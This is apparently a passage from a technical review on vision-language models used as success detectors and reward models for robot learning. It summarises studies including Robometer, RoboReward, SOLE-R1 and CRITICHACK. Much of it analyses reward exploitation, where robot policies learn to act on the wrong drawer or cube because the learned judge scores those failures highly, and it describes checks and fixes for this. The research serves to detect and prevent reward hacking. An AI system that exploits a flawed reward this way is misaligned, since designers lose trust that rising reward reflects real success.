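In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained such a classifier from Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter model. People watched recorded episodes and marked the moment of success. The researchers then cut each episode into eight-frame clips and labeled a clip "yes" if it ended after that moment and "no" otherwise. Without training on these clips, Flamingo's answers were close to chance.

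In one experiment, agents in a simulated house followed instructions such as "bring me the book from the living room". Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a classifier that another team had designed for this house. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

| Test episodes | Purpose-built classifier | Flamingo |
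|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and agents | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

People reach only about 88% on this measure because they sometimes disagree with one another. Flamingo did slightly better than chance on new tasks.

A second experiment used a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears. With the usual camera, purpose-built classifiers were more accurate than Flamingo on all six tasks. When Du and colleagues switched to a camera on the other side, three of the purpose-built classifiers fell to between 51% and 54% accuracy, while Flamingo lost less than 8 percentage points on every task. Pretraining made the classifier more tolerant of changes in the scene.

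Du and colleagues also used Flamingo to select successful demonstrations for a policy to imitate. The policy succeeded 30% of the time at inserting the large gear, compared with 33% when the purpose-built classifier selected the demonstrations. A policy that imitates a fixed set of recordings has little chance to exploit a classifier's errors. The researchers called for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a model as a reward.

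### Making failures out of successes

Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a classifier trained only on successes can minimize its loss by accepting everything. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from the successful demonstrations.

The first method, counterfactual relabeling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes the video, a language model writes instructions that the video would fulfill only partly or not at all, and a final check discards bad examples. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can be relabeled as a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". Lee and colleagues call this "inverse-HER". Fake Conditioning is similar, but it chooses instructions at random instead of using a language model to write ones that suit the scene. The second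 method, clipping, cuts the video off before the robot has finished and keeps the original instruction.

The trained models give each episode a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues chose this scale because policies in simulation improved faster with learned progress scores than with a learned yes-or-no reward. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples. The larger one, RoboReward-8B, had an average error of 0.67 points on their test set, the lowest of 22 models.

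The smaller version's average error was 0.85 when it was trained on both kinds of artificial failure, 1.08 without the clipped videos and 1.45 with neither kind. But on RoboArena, a part of the test set with real failures by robot policies, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and that its real failures also appear in the training data. Most of the other test failures were made with the same two methods as the artificial training failures, so the model may have improved partly by learning to recognize artificial failures.

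They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used real failures on a larger scale. Its dataset has over a million recordings, many of them failed attempts without a progress score. It's hard to say how much progress a robot made if it picked up a mug, dropped it and picked it up again, but much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer therefore learns to predict which of two videos better fulfills an instruction. It also learns to predict the progress and the probability of success at each frame.

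The worse video in a pair comes from one of three sources:

- a real failed or less successful attempt at the same instruction
- a video of a different task, which gets a progress score of zero under this instruction
- a successful video with part of it played backward, so that the robot appears to undo its work

Liang and colleagues measured how well the model's scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The result was 0.31 when the model learned only from progress scores, 0.54 when it also learned from comparisons between videos, and 0.64 when those comparisons included real failures.

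They also used both models to train a real arm that initially succeeded at a task 20% of the time. Success rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer seemed to avoid this problem, since it gave low scores to videos paired with another task's instruction.

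### Predicted success without real success

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, ran a harder test in which robots started with random movements and no demonstrations, so a model's score was their only guidance. Across 40 tasks, mostly simulated, policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks when the team's own model, SOLE-R1, supplied the reward, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. Robometer's own real-robot test was easier in one respect, because the arm could already do the task some of the time.

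For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress the model predicted with the highest true reward the policy achieved. A high prediction with a low true reward indicates exploitation. If both are low, the model scored the failures correctly but gave too little guidance for the policy to learn. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through exploitation, while SOLE-R1 more often gave too little guidance. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

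SOLE-R1 writes out what has changed in the video before it gives a progress score. Its training data include imperfect attempts, which Schroeder and colleagues made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and by reversing parts of real videos. A version trained without the written reasoning gave flatter and noisier rewards, so policies failed for lack of guidance. Exploitation increased substantially when they trained only on expert videos with simple reversals, and it also increased when they removed general training data about space and time. These results suggest that the model's resistance to exploitation came more from its training data than from its written reasoning.

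Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, recorded a case of exploitation when they used an unmodified Qwen3-VL model to judge whether a simulated arm had assembled a nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The model often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

Their method, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the model alone. A person provides a few labeled demonstrations, three per task in simulation. The program cuts each one off at every time step, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second vision-language model receives examples of the first model's mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

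$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of failures that the model rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it accepts. This repeats 100 times, and the whole search runs several times from different starting points.

For the task of putting a can in its place, the rewritten instruction lowered the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of successes accepted from 100% to 68.8%. The search kept it because it scores higher under the formula, at 1 + 0.007 = 1.007, than the original instruction, at 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, only slightly less than the rewritten one. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so they run several searches.

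The new instructions describe what objects look like and list conditions for success and failure. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper changes how the stick looks to the model. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well with Demo2Reward as with a hand-written test, and about 20% better than with the original instruction.

The 0% figure was measured on the same clips that guided the search. The failure clips all showed successful attempts that were not yet finished, and none showed the robot putting the wrong object in the right place. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instruction may work only under the visual conditions of the demonstrations.

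### The wrong drawer

Researchers usually evaluate these classifiers on recorded episodes. *FailBench* (2026) compares thirteen of them by balanced accuracy, and *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% for a new open model on 268 episodes from one type of robot. *CRITICHACK* (Luo et al., October 2026) shows that a policy can learn to act on the wrong object even though the classifier does well on recorded episodes and the policy's success rate rises during training.

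Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure*. The simulator measured both drawers exactly, but the reward models received only eight camera frames and the instruction.

This is the drawer task from the section on human labels. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of this policy with different rewards and tested each on the same 512 starting conditions. The true signal in the table is the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer is open.

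| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True signal | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The small increase under the true signal is within the margin of error. The policy, task and training method were the same throughout, so the learned rewards must have caused the increase in wrong-object failures.

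In Robometer's published recipe, the robot receives a penalty at every step, and the attempt ends once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the probability crossed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also crossed earlier on average in wrong-object failures, so the robot received fewer penalties in them.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but to only 10.0% with the true signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true signal. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two signals was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The difference in success was too small to be conclusive.

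### Why high accuracy did not help

The usual measure of how well a judge separates successes from failures is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall, but 0.539 when the only failures included were those that opened the wrong drawer.

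The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer's AUROC for these was 0.914. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

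According to the reweighting formula from the section on learned goal classifiers, training under a strong KL penalty makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Training on these scores should therefore make both successes and wrong-object failures more common, at the expense of the other failures, which averaged about 0.18.

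We can make a rough estimate by giving every attempt the average score for its kind. At a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the share of successes by $e^{1.28} \approx 3.6$, wrong-object failures by $e^{1.22} \approx 3.4$ and other failures by $e^{0.36} \approx 1.4$. After rescaling the shares to sum to 100%, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-object failures increase even though Robometer scores them slightly lower than successes on average.

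Luo and colleagues did the calculation with the individual scores and chose the penalty weight that matched the measured gain in reward. The calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases, now averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match would be surprising, since real training can also create new behavior.

In a second set of runs from a different starting policy, they compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, among attempts that had first failed for reasons other than a wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. The success rate rose, so a designer who tracked only that rate would have missed the new wrong-object failures.

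To find out why Robometer scored the wrong drawer so highly, Luo and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening scored 0.75, while videos of the top drawer, now the correct one, scored 0.60. Robometer's score depended on the kind of action but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

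Robometer's training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but these videos came from other tasks. Such videos often show a different scene or action, so a network can probably reject many of them without using the object's name. Luo and colleagues recommend training on hard negatives in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Counterfactual relabeling could supply some of these by pairing a video of the middle drawer opening with an instruction to open the upper one.

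Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. The drawer results are consistent with this, since task success, which Lee and colleagues measured, also rose in the drawer experiments. But the drawer results also show that average accuracy is a poor predictor of which failures will become more common.

### A check before training

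The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts, so a designer can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues base their check on this. They compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average score of the attempts it could replace.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, while a single training run took 5,040. Either a simulator or a person watching the videos can label the outcomes. The check also gives a warning on the physical robot, where Robometer's scores on videos from before training averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

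To make the comparison, the designer must know which outcomes replace one another. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. On the cube-stacking task, the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. With the wrong cube in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The check correctly predicted an increase in wrong stacks, which rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73. The check predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The average over all attempts was 0.34, below the 0.52 for wrong stacks, so a designer who used the drawer comparison here would have wrongly predicted an increase.

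The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. But the nine studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Someone also has to define the failures in advance, and a designer who had not thought of the upper drawer would have missed this failure.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also changed the reward so that moving the wrong object earns nothing. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position in the saved state for each of the eight frames. It leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers closed.

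This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. The success rate of policies trained with the new reward rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the true signal, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, within the margin of error. On the physical robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original images. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82%.

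Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule removed the reward for almost all of them. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

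The repair needs no labels, but it depends on a simulator that can restore and redraw every moment of an attempt. The physical robot benefited only because its policies were trained in simulation. A robot that learns directly in a kitchen would need another way to produce the altered images, and errors in those images could create new false positives.

Labels are an alternative where there is no such simulator. For the second drawer policy, Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labeled attempts, including some by policies that had trained on learned rewards. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so the vision-language model added no measurable benefit once a few hundred labels were available for this task. The labels came from the simulator,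 but people could provide them from videos.

Resetting the other objects also removes evidence that a designer may want. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the altered images show the glass standing, so the policy isn't penalized. Mistakes with the named object remain in the images, but the model may still miss them. A mug lying on its side on the coaster would still be on its side after the reset, and Robometer would have to recognize from the original instruction that the designer didn't want this.
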